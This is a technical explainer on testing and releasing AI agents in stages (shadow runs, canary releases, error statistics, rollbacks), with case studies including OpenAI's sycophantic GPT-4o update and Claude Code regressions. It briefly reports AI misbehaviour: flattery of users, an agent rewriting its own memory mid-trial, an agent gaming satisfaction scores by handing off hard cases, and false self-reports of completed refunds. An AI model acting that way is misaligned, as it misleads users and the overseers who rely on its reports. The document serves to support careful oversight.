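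Serious errors need their own limit, separate from overall accuracy. Wang's new model approved 27.3% of the carers whom the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for the old model. It was still slightly more accurate overall because it wrongly rejected far fewer suitable carers. A refund agent with the same tendency would refuse fewer honest customers but pay more dishonest ones, and the shop would have to work out whether it could afford that. The tendency showed up only when the scheduler judged the cases, not when Wang compared the new model's decisions with the old model's.

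An agent that meets these conditions is ready for a small amount of real work. Zhao and colleagues grade a shadow workflow as evidence that people use a system, and give their highest grade only to controlled comparisons of what happens when it acts. CHAP has a trial mode between shadow mode and ordinary operation, in which the agent's results can reach people but somebody reviews every one. The shop could do this with 100 requests a day before it lets the agent pay without review.

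The agent should return to shadow mode whenever its decisions may have changed, for example after a new model or a rewritten prompt. The same applies when the requests change, for example because the shop starts selling in another country or adopts a new returns policy. If the agent makes bad decisions in live work, the shop should correct it and shadow it again, but if it makes double payments, it should go back to the staging environment.

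By then, however, the staff may no longer be handling refunds, so the new version can only be compared with the older version of the agent. Two versions built on the same model are likely to share many errors. *Trace2Policy* proposes letting high-confidence cases where the agent and people agree gradually bypass human review. This frees people for harder cases, but it also removes checks that could reveal errors the agent and people share. The shop can keep an independent comparison by having employees handle a random 1% of requests, or 100 a day, without seeing the agent's answers.

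## Running a canary release: who gets the new version, how many, and what is measured

In a canary release, the refund agent pays real customers without anybody reviewing each payment first. Suppose the shop gives a new version 5% of the work, or 500 requests a day, and leaves the rest to the current version as the control group. Before the trial starts, the shop has to decide which customers the new version will serve, how long the trial will last, what to count and what would end it. Changing any of these during the trial makes the results hard to interpret.

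The calculations in this section assume that every error is visible as soon as the agent makes it. Double refunds surface later, so the numbers here are a best case for them.

### Assigning customers instead of requests

Choosing 5% of requests at random is the easiest way to split the work, but it can attribute errors to the wrong version because an agent leaves notes that later requests depend on. A service that keeps nothing from one request to the next doesn't have this problem. Suppose the new version handles a complaint on Monday and wrongly records that the customer accepted a voucher. On Wednesday the customer writes again, and the old version reads the note and refuses the refund. The new version's mistake then appears in the shop's figures as the old version's. Google describes a similar problem in web services, where the canary's answer can change a customer's next request, which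 may go to the control group.

If requests were assigned at random, with 5% going to the new version, 14% of customers who make three requests would get the new version at least once (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14), and 99.9% of those would also get the old one. Assigning by customer avoids this mixing and keeps the share of people exposed at 5%. The shop can use a fixed formula to spread customer numbers evenly over the values 0 to 99, then give the new version to customers with values from 0 to 4. Each customer then gets the same version every time. Cases that the old version has already opened should stay with it.

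For a programming agent, it makes sense to assign versions by project, because each task builds on code from earlier tasks. The tests in *How can we assess human-agent interactions* (2025) instead assigned a variant of a programming agent to each new conversation, so one user could use several variants. The tests ran for two to three weeks and collected at least 150 ratings per variant. Assigning by conversation yields more comparisons from the same users, but if one variant leaves a bad shortcut in the code, the next has to work around it and may get a low rating for the first one's mistake.

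Some effects of the new version reach the control group even when the shop assigns by customer. The new version might write a product note that both versions read, or call the payment service so often that the service slows down for everybody. Both groups then get worse, and the difference between them shrinks. Assigning whole warehouses would separate the groups better, but with only six warehouses, one bad week at one of them could badly distort the comparison. Google advises checking fixed limits as well as differences, so the shop might also require that no more than 1% of payments fail in either group.

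Google considers it risky to compare results before and after a release instead of using a control group, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any measurement. If the shop moved everybody to the new version on Monday and compared that week with the previous one, the difference could come from the time of year rather than the new version. Refund requests in the first week of January, for example, differ from those in December whichever version answers them.

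The shop can also limit what the new version may do. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) suggests restricting the kinds of tool, the number of tool calls and the data that an agent under trial can use, as well as its share of requests. A £50 limit on refunds would reduce the cost of each mistake, but the shop would learn nothing about how the agent handles a £600 refund. For a fair comparison, the shop would need to compare the agent's refunds with the control group's refunds under £50.

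### Keeping the version fixed

The results of a canary release apply only to the version that produced them, but many agents change as they work, by writing lessons into a memory or rewriting their own instructions. Lonkar argues that an agent must not be able to change itself during the canary, because the version being observed would no longer be the one that passed the earlier tests.

Suppose that two days into a six-day canary, the refund agent writes in its memory that it should pay quickly when a customer threatens a bad review. The shop counts 3,000 clean tasks over the six days, but only 2,000 came from the agent with that note, which is the one it is about to release. So the shop should keep every part of the agent unchanged during the canary, including any lessons it carries from one customer to another. A model supplied by an outside company needs particular care, because some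 model names point to whatever version is newest. The agent can still write notes on individual cases, because that is part of its job.

If an agent learns during use, Lonkar would either treat each changed version as a new candidate or require a separate method designed for such learning. The first option requires a new canary release for every change, which few operators would tolerate. As a compromise, operators could collect the changes and release them together as the next version.

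The control group should also stay fixed. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results.

### How many tasks it takes

In Google's example of a failing web service, the new version failed on 20% of its requests but received only 5% of traffic, which kept the overall failure rate down to 1%. This limits the harm to users, but a 1% rate can look like ordinary noise. Google therefore measures each version separately, which makes the 20% rate obvious. Subtler faults are even harder to see in the overall rate. If the old refund agent makes errors on 1% of requests and the new one on 1.5%, a 5% canary raises the shop's overall rate only from 1% to 1.025%.

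A fault that affects one request in five will almost certainly appear within the first 20 requests. Rare faults take much longer.

| True error rate | Chance of at least one error on day 1 (500 tasks) | By day 6 (3,000 tasks) | By day 15 (7,500 tasks) | Errors a day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 39% | 95% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 5% | 26% | 53% | 1 |

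As with the supervisor's checks in shadow mode, a run of tasks without errors sets an upper limit on the likely error rate. At 95% confidence, that limit is about three divided by the number of tasks, so after 3,000 clean tasks, or six days, the shop can say the rate is below about 0.1%. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean ten errors a day once the agent handles all 10,000 daily requests. The shop could tolerate ten clumsy emails a day, but not ten that disclose another customer's address.

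Comparing two error rates takes more tasks than looking for a first error. Statisticians usually plan for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. With error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of tasks needed in each group is then roughly:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling an error rate of 1.5% from one of 1% takes about 7,700 tasks in each group, or a little over 15 days at 500 a day. The control group handles far more than that. If the shop can count errors in all of its requests, it knows the old version's rate almost exactly, and about 4,800 canary tasks are enough. If somebody has to inspect each task by hand, equal groups make better use of the inspector's time. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed, so telling 1.25% from 1% takes about 28,000 in each group, or 56 days.

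A canary of this size can therefore find new, fairly common faults, but it is poor at detecting a small rise in an error that the old version also makes. A larger share would be faster. At 20% of the work, the 7,700 tasks take four days, and if errors show at once, about as many customers are harmed before the shop notices as at 5%. The reason to keep the share small is that errors may show late, and each day of delay harms four times as many customers at 20% as at 5%.

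Very large companies can use smaller shares. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes customer-support agents at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, where new versions start with 1–5% of traffic. For an agent that answers questions about card deliveries, the team launched every variant at 1% and then increased its share. At the invented shop, 1% is only 100 requests a day, so collecting 3,000 would take a month.

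The trial also has to cover the conditions under which faults are likely to appear. A canary that runs only on quiet nights won't find faults that appear only under heavy load. For the shop, a trial from Monday to Thursday would miss the weekend, when more customers write and the payment service may be slower.

### Errors that come in clusters

All of these figures are calculated as if each task were an independent test of the agent, which is rarely true. If the agent misreads the terms of one customer's gift card, it will probably misread them again on that customer's next request, so the second request adds little information.

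A standard correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per customer and ρ measures how alike one customer's tasks are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 3,000 clean tasks came from 1,000 customers with three each, and ρ is 0.5, they count as only 1,500 independent tasks. The upper limit on the error rate is then 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The reduction can be much larger for a programming agent. With 20 tasks per project and a ρ of 0.3, 3,000 tasks count as about 450. Lonkar likewise notes that treating several test cases from one user session as independent understates the uncertainty.

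Running the trial for longer with the same customers helps less than it seems to. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, found strong correlations from day to day in the experiments of the technology company Meta, and they replace the number of days t with a smaller effective number:

effective days = t² ÷ (the sum of the correlations between all pairs of days)

The sum includes each day's correlation with itself, which is 1. If the correlation between any two different days were 0.2, a 14-day trial would give about as much information as four independent days (196 ÷ 50.4 ≈ 3.9).

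Errors can also cluster in time. The payment service may run normally for three weeks and then slow down for one afternoon, when the agent makes 15 double refunds in an hour. Six clean days before that afternoon are weak evidence about how the agent behaves when the service is slow, however many requests it handled in those days.

### Looking at the results early

Anyone watching real payments will check the figures before the 15 days are up, but an ordinary statistical test is designed for only one check. Each extra check is another chance for random variation to look like a fault, so someone who keeps testing until the result is significant will often get a false alarm.

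Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, measured how often repeated testing gives a false alarm. At Netflix, where they work, they had seen developers repeat tests during canaries that were designed to be run only once. They simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Each test was supposed to give a false alarm 5% of the time. Two common tests gave false alarms in 57 and 64 of the 100 comparisons. A sequential test, which allows for repeated checks, gave none.

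Abraham Wald developed sequential testing in the 1940s, and a simple version needs only a running score. Suppose the shop knows from long experience that the old agent makes errors on 1% of requests, and it wants to stop the new one if its rate is 1.5%. The score starts at 1. An error is 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate, so each error multiplies the score by 1.5. A request without an error is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so each one multiplies the score by about 0.995 (0.985 ÷ 0.99). If the shop stops the new agent when the score reaches 20, the chance of stopping an agent whose true rate is 1% is at most one in 20, no matter how often the shop checks the score.

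If the new version makes five errors in the first 500 tasks, the score is about 0.6 and the canary continues. If it makes 15, the score is about 38 and the shop stops the canary on the first day. If the true error rate is 1.5%, reaching a score of 20 takes about 2,700 tasks on average, or between five and six days. This simple score assumes that tasks are independent and that the old error rate is known exactly, so a real comparison with a control group would take longer.

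Netflix's test compares the full range of results in each group instead of the averages, because a new version can have the same average waiting time as the old one while a few users wait far longer. In one canary, the test took about 65 seconds to detect an increase in the time films took to start. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped playback on several kinds of device. The one-look tests that Netflix had used before would have needed 30 minutes or more. A canary for a refund agent is unlikely to be this fast, because Netflix has an enormous number of viewers and playback faults give a signal within seconds.

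Being able to check the results at any time also makes the estimate less precise. After 3,000 observations, Lindon and colleagues' method has a margin of error of about five percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a method that checks only once. Both margins are far too wide for an error rate near 1%. For errors that the shop can count, a test designed for counts is better, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020), which compares how often events occur in each group.

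An operator that can limit itself to planned looks at the data loses less. Perini and colleagues plan daily looks from the fifth day until a last day fixed in advance. On about 2,000 of Meta's online experiments, their rule would have ended the average experiment after eight days instead of 14. The rule works only if people obey it, because an experimenter who ignores a signal to abandon a feature and keeps collecting data gives the feature more chances to reach the launch threshold by luck. Perini and colleagues therefore want software to carry out the decision, with exceptions only for data problems that the team has defined beforehand.

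### OpenAI's update of April 2025

None of this arithmetic helps if the shop counts the wrong thing, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The model did well in most offline tests. OpenAI then ran an A/B test that measured users' ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times report, reports that this version, known internally as "HH", won the test because users came back more often.

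Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to its quantitative results. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and on Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

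A bigger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong decision. Users often like flattery when they receive it, so they rate it highly. Their ratings had also helped train the model, which made them a poor independent check on it. Similarly, the refund agent would get excellent customer ratings if it paid every claim, including dishonest ones.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when an A/B test looks good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would be a better measure but takes longer to collect.

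### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but the company's own tests found little. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reasons less by default, to shorten long waits | March 4 | April 7 | It seemed less intelligent |
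| The system clears old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 | April 10 | It was forgetful and repetitive, and made odd tool choices |
| A new instruction limits the length of Claude's messages | April 16 | April 20 | The quality of its code fell |

Anthropic made the first change knowing that, in its tests, the change had slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. That looked like a good trade, but users disagreed, and most of them never changed the default.

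The second change was meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made the system clear it on every later turn as well, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. The change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug, and finding the cause took more than a week.

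The third change limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks and saw no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests with individual lines of the prompt removed, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A canary with a good measure of success might have found such a drop quickly. If the agent's success rate fell from 70% to 67%, about 3,800 tasks in each group would be enough to detect it, which is not many for a popular product. The idle-session bug is harder to detect because it affected only some sessions. Suppose one session in ten is idle for over an hour, and the bug lowers success in those from 70% to 50%. Overall success then falls by only two points, which takes about 8,400 sessions in each group to detect. If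 the operator measures idle sessions separately, it needs only about 90 of them in each group, or about 900 sessions per group in total.

Somebody has to think of separating the idle sessions, but checking every subgroup would produce too many false alarms. If an operator checks 20 independent subgroups and allows each a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. It's better to choose a few subgroups in advance, starting with those the change was meant to affect, which in this case were the idle sessions.

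Anthropic has promised to test every change to Claude Code's prompt more broadly and on each model separately, and to have more of its staff use the exact public version. It has also promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence.

### Measures that suit an agent

An agent's own report is a bad measure of whether it succeeded, as Advani's false refund confirmations showed. It is better to measure what people do with the agent's work afterwards.

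Cursor, which makes a programming agent, tracks how much of the agent's code is still in the user's project after fixed intervals. Heule and Katz call this the "Keep Rate" in *Continually improving our agent harness*. Cursor also uses a language model to check the user's next message for signs of satisfaction, such as going on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error message. In one A/B test, a more expensive model for summarising earlier work made almost no difference to quality, so the company dropped the idea.

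The refund agent could use similar measures, though each has a blind spot.

| Measure | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reopened cases | Missing payments, confusing emails, wrong refusals | Mistakes in the customer's favour |
| Reversals by staff | Wrong amounts, refunds on the wrong order | Anything the staff don't look at |
| Later edits to the agent's notes | False or incomplete records | False notes that everybody believes |
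| Cases handed to a person | Requests the agent can't manage | Requests it wrongly thinks it can manage |
| Customer ratings | Rudeness, delay, poor explanations | Overpayment and flattery |
| Audits of random cases | Anything an expert can find in the records | Rare errors, and facts that aren't in the records |

A customer who has received £40 too much doesn't reopen the case and may give a good rating. Audits are the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on somebody complaining or noticing by chance, and the only one with a reasonable chance of catching the double refund, provided the auditor checks the payment record instead of the agent's log. At three minutes a case, checking 50 random cases from each version takes an employee five hours a day. If the 300 canary cases checked over six days contain no errors, the shop can put the new version's error rate below about 1%. As in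 shadow mode, the auditor shouldn't know which version handled which case.

It also helps to count the mistakes an agent makes during a task. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's explanation that its tests missed an earlier decline in quality, in 2025, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An agent that needs three attempts where it used to need one may still finish the task, so its success rate doesn't change. If the agent pays people, an increase in retries is itself a warning sign.

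A single measure can also mislead when the agent influences which tasks it gets. Nubank tracks the share of requests its agents resolve without a person, customer satisfaction, how often an agent hands a case over, and the error rate. Gupta and colleagues warn that an agent can raise customer satisfaction by passing difficult cases and frustrated customers to human staff. Compared with the first version, the best card-delivery agent raised the satisfaction score by 37 percentage points and the share of requests resolved without a person by 29, so it can't have gained satisfaction just by handing over more cases.

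Customers also change their behaviour. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Hannah Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that draft emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the better model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the other on 30%. Because the better model's first drafts are so good, most of its users return with difficult requests, while the other model's users mostly stay with routine ones. Over two rounds, the better model succeeds 81% of the time and the worse one 87%. An A/B test based only on overall success rates would favour the worse model. Reporting results separately for each type of task reveals the mistake.

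The shop also has to keep the list of measures short, and Google recommends no more than about a dozen. With 12 independent measures and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, a version with no faults would fail at least one of them 46% of the time. Lowering each measure's false-alarm rate to about 0.4% brings the overall rate down to 5%, but makes real faults harder to detect.

### Deciding when to stop

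Lonkar says a canary needs an explicit stopping condition and somebody with the authority to stop it. As with the shadow run, the shop should decide both before the canary starts.

The shop might stop the new version immediately after a single serious error, such as paying more than an order was worth, paying twice for one order or sending one customer's details to another. For ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong deadline, it can stop when the running score reaches 20. It also needs a condition for success, such as 7,700 tasks without reaching either limit and an audit no worse than the control group's. Lindon and colleagues give a more exact condition for success, which ends the test once any remaining difference is almost certainly too small to matter.

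Software can decide whether a canary passes. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's internal service for judging canaries, which tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control group and returns a pass or a fail. If any single check fails, the release fails. The service gives no confidence score, to prevent each team from inventing its own rule for acting on one. At the time, it evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day.

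Davidovič and Beyer also describe a way to defeat the service. Because it learns what is normal for each system, it eventually treats a fault as normal if a team keeps retrying the release that fails. Even without such learning, retrying weakens a test. If a bad version has a 20% chance of passing once, it has a 36% chance of passing at least once in two attempts. After a failure, the shop should find the cause before it tries the same version again. Google points out that a failed canary isn't necessarily at fault, since it shares systems with the control group, but it is still safer to stop the release before investigating.

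*Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment*, from the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), similarly recommends testing an agent's behaviour before release, then using a canary or blue-green deployment with alarms that restore the previous version within minutes if quality falls below a threshold. The tests measure how often the agent completes its tasks, makes things up or chooses the wrong tool. AWS suggests setting the thresholds at the current version's level and tightening them as the agent improves. It also recommends triggering a rollback on purpose during testing, because an untested procedure may fail when a team needs it.

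### What a rollback leaves behind

Rolling back an agent means restoring its earlier prompt, model, tool versions and settings together. If the new version stored its memory in a new format, the old one may not be able to read it. Lonkar recommends saving a snapshot of the memory beforehand or making the format change reversible. Restoring a snapshot also erases the correct notes made since it was saved, so a better plan is to label every note with the version that wrote it and remove only the suspect ones.

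When the shop stops the canary, the new version may be in the middle of 60 conversations. Letting it finish them exposes more customers to the fault, but if the old version takes over, it has to continue from another agent's reasoning. Cursor has the same problem whenever a user changes models during a conversation. Heule and Katz report that the conversation history is unlike anything the second model was trained on, and that Cursor adds instructions to stop that model from calling tools that only the first one had. They generally advise staying with one model for a whole conversation. For 60 refund cases, the simplest solution is to give them to the staff.

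Promises made by the new version also still stand after a rollback. If it told 40 customers to expect their money by Friday, the old version may have no information about that promise unless it is in the record. Any payment still in the evening queue will go out at 6 p.m. unless somebody cancels it. Payments and emails that have already gone out need compensation, which the shop can arrange only if it can list everything the new version did. Each payment, email and edit should therefore carry the version's name from the first day of the canary, because reconstructing the list later from 500 cases a day is slow. A practice rollback should include switching the software back, producing this list and finding the open promises on it.

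## How long to wait at each stage when errors show late

The canary calculations so far assumed that every error shows as soon as the agent makes it. When errors take days or weeks to show, the count on any day misses most of the recent ones, and the new version looks better than it is. The shop can work out how much better it looks if it knows roughly how long its errors take to show.

### Errors made and errors visible

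Suppose the new version handles n tasks a day and makes an error on a fraction p of them. By day T it has made n·p·T errors. Let F(u) be the share of errors that show within u days. An error made on day t has had T − t days in which to show, so the chance that it is visible by day T is F(T − t). Adding up these chances for all the errors made between day 0 and day T gives

visible errors by day T = n·p × ∫₀ᵀ F(u) du

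Suppose the refund agent handles 500 canary tasks a day and makes a new kind of error on 1% of them, or five a day. Suppose also that these errors take 14 days to show on average, and that an error still hidden has the same chance of showing on any day, about 7%. The delays then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of errors that show within u days is F(u) = 1 − e^(−u/14). After T days, the expected number of visible errors is 5 × [T − 14 × (1 − e^(−T/14))].

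| Day | Errors made | Visible | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.7 | 9.3 |
| 7 | 35 | 7 | 28 |
| 14 | 70 | 26 | 44 |
| 28 | 140 | 79 | 61 |
| 56 | 280 | 211 | 69 |

After two days, the shop has about an even chance of having seen no errors. If it treats that as a pass and gives everyone the new version, the agent makes 100 errors a day from then on, and the total reaches about 1,210 by day 14, compared with 70 if the shop stays at 5%.

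A full release also reveals errors faster, so the shop would stop it before day 14, but the agent would still make more errors than at 5%. Suppose the shop stops the release once it has seen 20 errors. After a full release on day 2, it sees the twentieth early on day 5, when the agent has already made about 240. At 5%, it sees the twentieth on about day 12, when the agent has made only 60.

The last column of the table levels off near 70, which is five errors a day times an average delay of 14 days before an error shows. After that, about 70 errors stay hidden however long the canary runs, because the agent makes new ones as the old ones show. After a full release, the same calculation gives 1,400 hidden errors.

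The shop can avoid this by running the new version for two days, then restoring the old one and watching the 1,000 finished cases. The agent makes only ten errors in those two days, of which between six and seven are visible by day 16 and about nine by day 30. A continuous canary would have made 80 errors by day 16. The pause is a good choice when each error is serious, but ten errors are too few to measure a rate precisely, and two days of requests include fewer unusual cases than a month of them.

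### Reading the early results

A clean result is also weaker evidence when errors show late. Six days of the canary give 3,000 tasks, and if all errors showed immediately, seeing none would put the error rate below about 0.1%. With an average delay of 14 days, those 3,000 tasks count as only about 560 under the formula, and the limit rises to roughly 0.5%. The canary has to run for a little over 15 days in total to bring the limit back down to about 0.1%.

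Comparing the canary with the control group can mislead even more. Suppose both versions make the same error on 1% of requests. Today's complaints about the old version come from weeks of earlier work, so they arrive at the full rate of five a day for every 500 daily requests. On its second day, the new version doesn't have those weeks of work behind it, so it draws only about 0.7 complaints a day and wrongly looks seven times better. The shop can prevent this by counting, in both groups, only complaints about requests that arrived since the canary began.

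### When the average delay isn't enough

Delays that average 14 days can follow very different patterns. If they are exponential, the shop sees 26 errors in the first two weeks, and a week is nearly always long enough to see at least one. If every error took exactly 14 days to show, the shop would see none in the first two weeks and 70 by day 28. To decide how soon a canary could reveal a new kind of fault, the shop therefore needs to know how quickly the fastest errors show. The average matters more for measuring how common the fault is.

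Most agents also make several kinds of error. Suppose half of the refund agent's errors are wrong amounts in emails, which customers report after a day on average, and half are false notes in customer records, which take 27 days on average to be discovered. The average delay is again 14 days. After two weeks, the shop has seen about 40 of the 70 errors, including only eight of the 35 false notes. It might fix the emails, watch the complaints fall and release a version that still writes false notes. The shop should set a separate wait for each kind of error that matters and use the longest.

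How long the double refund takes to show depends on when in the month the canary begins. The bookkeeper's month-end check is 30 days away if the canary begins on the 1st, but less than a week away if it begins on the 25th. At one double refund in 200 requests, six days at 5% of traffic would produce about 15 for the bookkeeper to find. Starting shortly before a scheduled check takes no extra resources, and an operator who knows the dates of the audits, invoices and stocktakes that could expose an error can plan the stages around them.

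### Estimating the time to show

The shop can estimate F from its past errors if it records the day each error happened and the day somebody noticed it. The share noticed within seven days is an estimate of F(7). The date the error happened is harder to find and usually has to come from the log.

Slow errors are more likely to be missing from the list of known errors, because nobody has found them yet. If the shop looks at errors made in the last 30 days, one that takes 40 days to show can't be on the list. If errors actually take 14 days to show on average, those on the list would average about seven. The shop would then believe that well over half of its canary's errors were visible on day 14, when the real share is 37%. Using 90 days of records raises the estimated average to only about 11.5 days. Epidemiologists face the same problem when estimating the incubation period of a new disease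 during an outbreak, because people who will fall ill later aren't yet in the data.

A simple remedy is to use only errors made at least three months ago, since nearly all the errors that will ever show have shown by then. But the estimate then relies on older data, and a new version may make kinds of errors the old one never did. An estimate based on human staff may be too short for an agent. An employee who sends a refund to the wrong person may realise it an hour later, but an agent doesn't go back to a request it has closed.

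Even old records omit errors that nobody reports, such as overpayments that customers don't mention. The shop can estimate how many there are by auditing a random sample of old cases. Suppose an auditor checks 300 requests from three months ago and finds six errors, only two of which customers or staff had reported. F then levels off at about a third instead of reaching 1, so the shop should expect to see only about a third of its errors however long it waits. Six errors are too few for a precise estimate, but a rough one is still better than assuming that every case without a reported error was handled correctly.

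The shop can also plant errors. It could make ten duplicate payments to an account it owns and record how long the bookkeeper takes to report them. This measures how well the check works without harming customers, but it doesn't cover errors that only customers can notice.

### Waiting again at each larger stage

In a staged rollout, each larger share of traffic exposes rarer errors, which also take time to show. If an error affects one request in 10,000, an agent handling 1% of the shop's traffic makes it about once in 100 days. At 25%, the agent makes the error every four days, and it then takes another two weeks on average to show. An operator who waits 14 days at the first stage and one day at each later stage would see the common errors in time but discover the rare ones after the full release.

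Waiting 14 days each at 1%, 5% and 25% takes six weeks. If the agent makes the error in 1% of cases throughout, it makes 434 errors, compared with 4,200 if everyone had received the new version on the first day. Most of the 434 come from the 25% stage, so the shop should do as much of its waiting as possible in the earlier stages. About five errors would be visible by the end of the first stage, which is enough to stop the rollout if the error is of a new kind.

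### Microsoft's Gandalf

Large operators of computer systems face the same trade-off between deciding quickly and catching late faults. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, handles it by making two judgements on each update, using a system described in *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). The system collects crashes, restarts, failed requests and other signs of trouble from across Azure, works out which recent update probably caused them, and can stop that update from spreading.

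Gandalf's fast judgement uses faults from the hour before and the hour after each update and takes about five minutes. Most catastrophic faults appear within an hour of the update. The slow judgement uses a 30-day window and takes about three hours to compute, and it can stop an update that the fast one has let through. In one case, Gandalf detected a fault more than 32 hours after an update. The fault affected only a few machines over a long period, so there was no sudden rise in failures. Faults like this usually appear only when a customer does something specific, such as opening a certain folder or turning on a certain service.

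In another case, machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours after an update to their networking software. The update installed a new driver on all of them, but its script skipped the matching firmware on one hardware revision. Gandalf traced the crashes to the right update at the canary stage, although many other updates were under way on the same machines. Microsoft says some hidden faults take several days to appear.

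The longer a fault takes to appear, the harder it is to tell which change caused it. Azure makes more than 300 updates a day, and 45% of its clusters of machines receive more than one. Gandalf therefore gives a fault in the first hour after an update eight times the weight of one that appears after more than three days. This reduces the number of faults attributed to the wrong update, but it can also cause such mistakes when a fault appears late. In an example from Li and colleagues, a faulty update deleted an important folder without any immediate effect. A different update later failed because it needed the folder, and Gandalf attributed the failure to that second update.

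The refund agent's notes can cause the same confusion, because one version may refuse a refund based on a false note from another. The version labels that the shop adds for a rollback also let an investigator trace the refusal to the version that wrote the note.

For updates to the machines that run customers' work, Li and colleagues report a precision of 92.4%, so about one alarm in 13 was false. They report a recall, the share of real faults that Gandalf caught, of 100%, because bad updates caused no serious outages in the period. A late fault that nobody traced to an update would not have lowered that figure. For the services through which customers manage their machines, they report a recall of 99.8%, but they count 37 real faults caught and two missed, which by the usual definition is about 95%. The 99.8% seems to be the share of all the roughly 1,200 updates in which Gandalf missed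 nothing. Either figure is a good result. Of the updates that Gandalf stopped, 99.2% were stopped during the trial stages.

Waiting for late evidence helps only if people act on it, and they sometimes overrule such a system because the fault seems unrelated to their change. One Azure team dismissed Gandalf's first alarm for that reason and had the update released to the next stage, where Gandalf raised the same alarm. The team then investigated and found that its update was at fault.

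### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

The formula covers errors that only need time to show, such as those exposed by a customer's bank statement or the end of the month, which arrive whatever the shop does. Other errors need a trigger, which may not occur during the wait. If a trigger occurs at random once every 60 days on average, a 14-day wait has only a 21% chance of including it, and the shop would have to wait 180 days for a 95% chance. If the trigger depends on somebody's decision, no length of wait is sure to include it.

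Google released a fault of this kind in 2025 in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to its cloud service has permission and stays within the customer's quota. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata republished as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google added a new type of quota check on May 29 and released the code region by region, as its procedures required. Every region stayed healthy. But the new code ran only after a certain kind of change to the quota policies, and nobody made such a change during the rollout, so the rollout didn't test it.

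On June 12, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle a blank field, so Service Control crashed worldwide, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Engineers started work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. Google had built in a switch to turn off the new check and had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. In the largest regions, recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes because so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that some effects lasted about seven hours and lists OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare among the companies affected.

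Waiting longer in each region would have made no difference unless somebody had happened to change a policy in that time. A count of days or requests without errors is evidence only about code that has run. An operator can record which parts of the new version real work has used, and check that record before widening the release. For the refund agent, the operator would check whether the canary has encountered a timeout, a cancelled card, a gift-card order and any other case the new version handles differently.

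Google released its code in stages, but not the policy that set off the crash. If the database had copied the policy to one region and waited, only that region would have failed. Google has promised to spread such data gradually, with enough time to detect problems. Changes to the documents an agent reads need stages too. The shop might release a new version of its agent to 5% of customers and then, a month later, change the returns policy for all customers in one afternoon. The new text could trigger a fault that did not appear during the canary release.

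Google also says it would have caught the fault in staging if a feature flag had controlled the new check. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks how Google can know that, when the fault took two weeks to appear in live use. A flag alone wouldn't have produced the blank field that triggered the fault. It would have helped if somebody had tested the check by hand when turning it on, or if the bad policy had arrived while the flag was on in only a few regions. If the flag had been on everywhere by June 12, the outage would have been the same.

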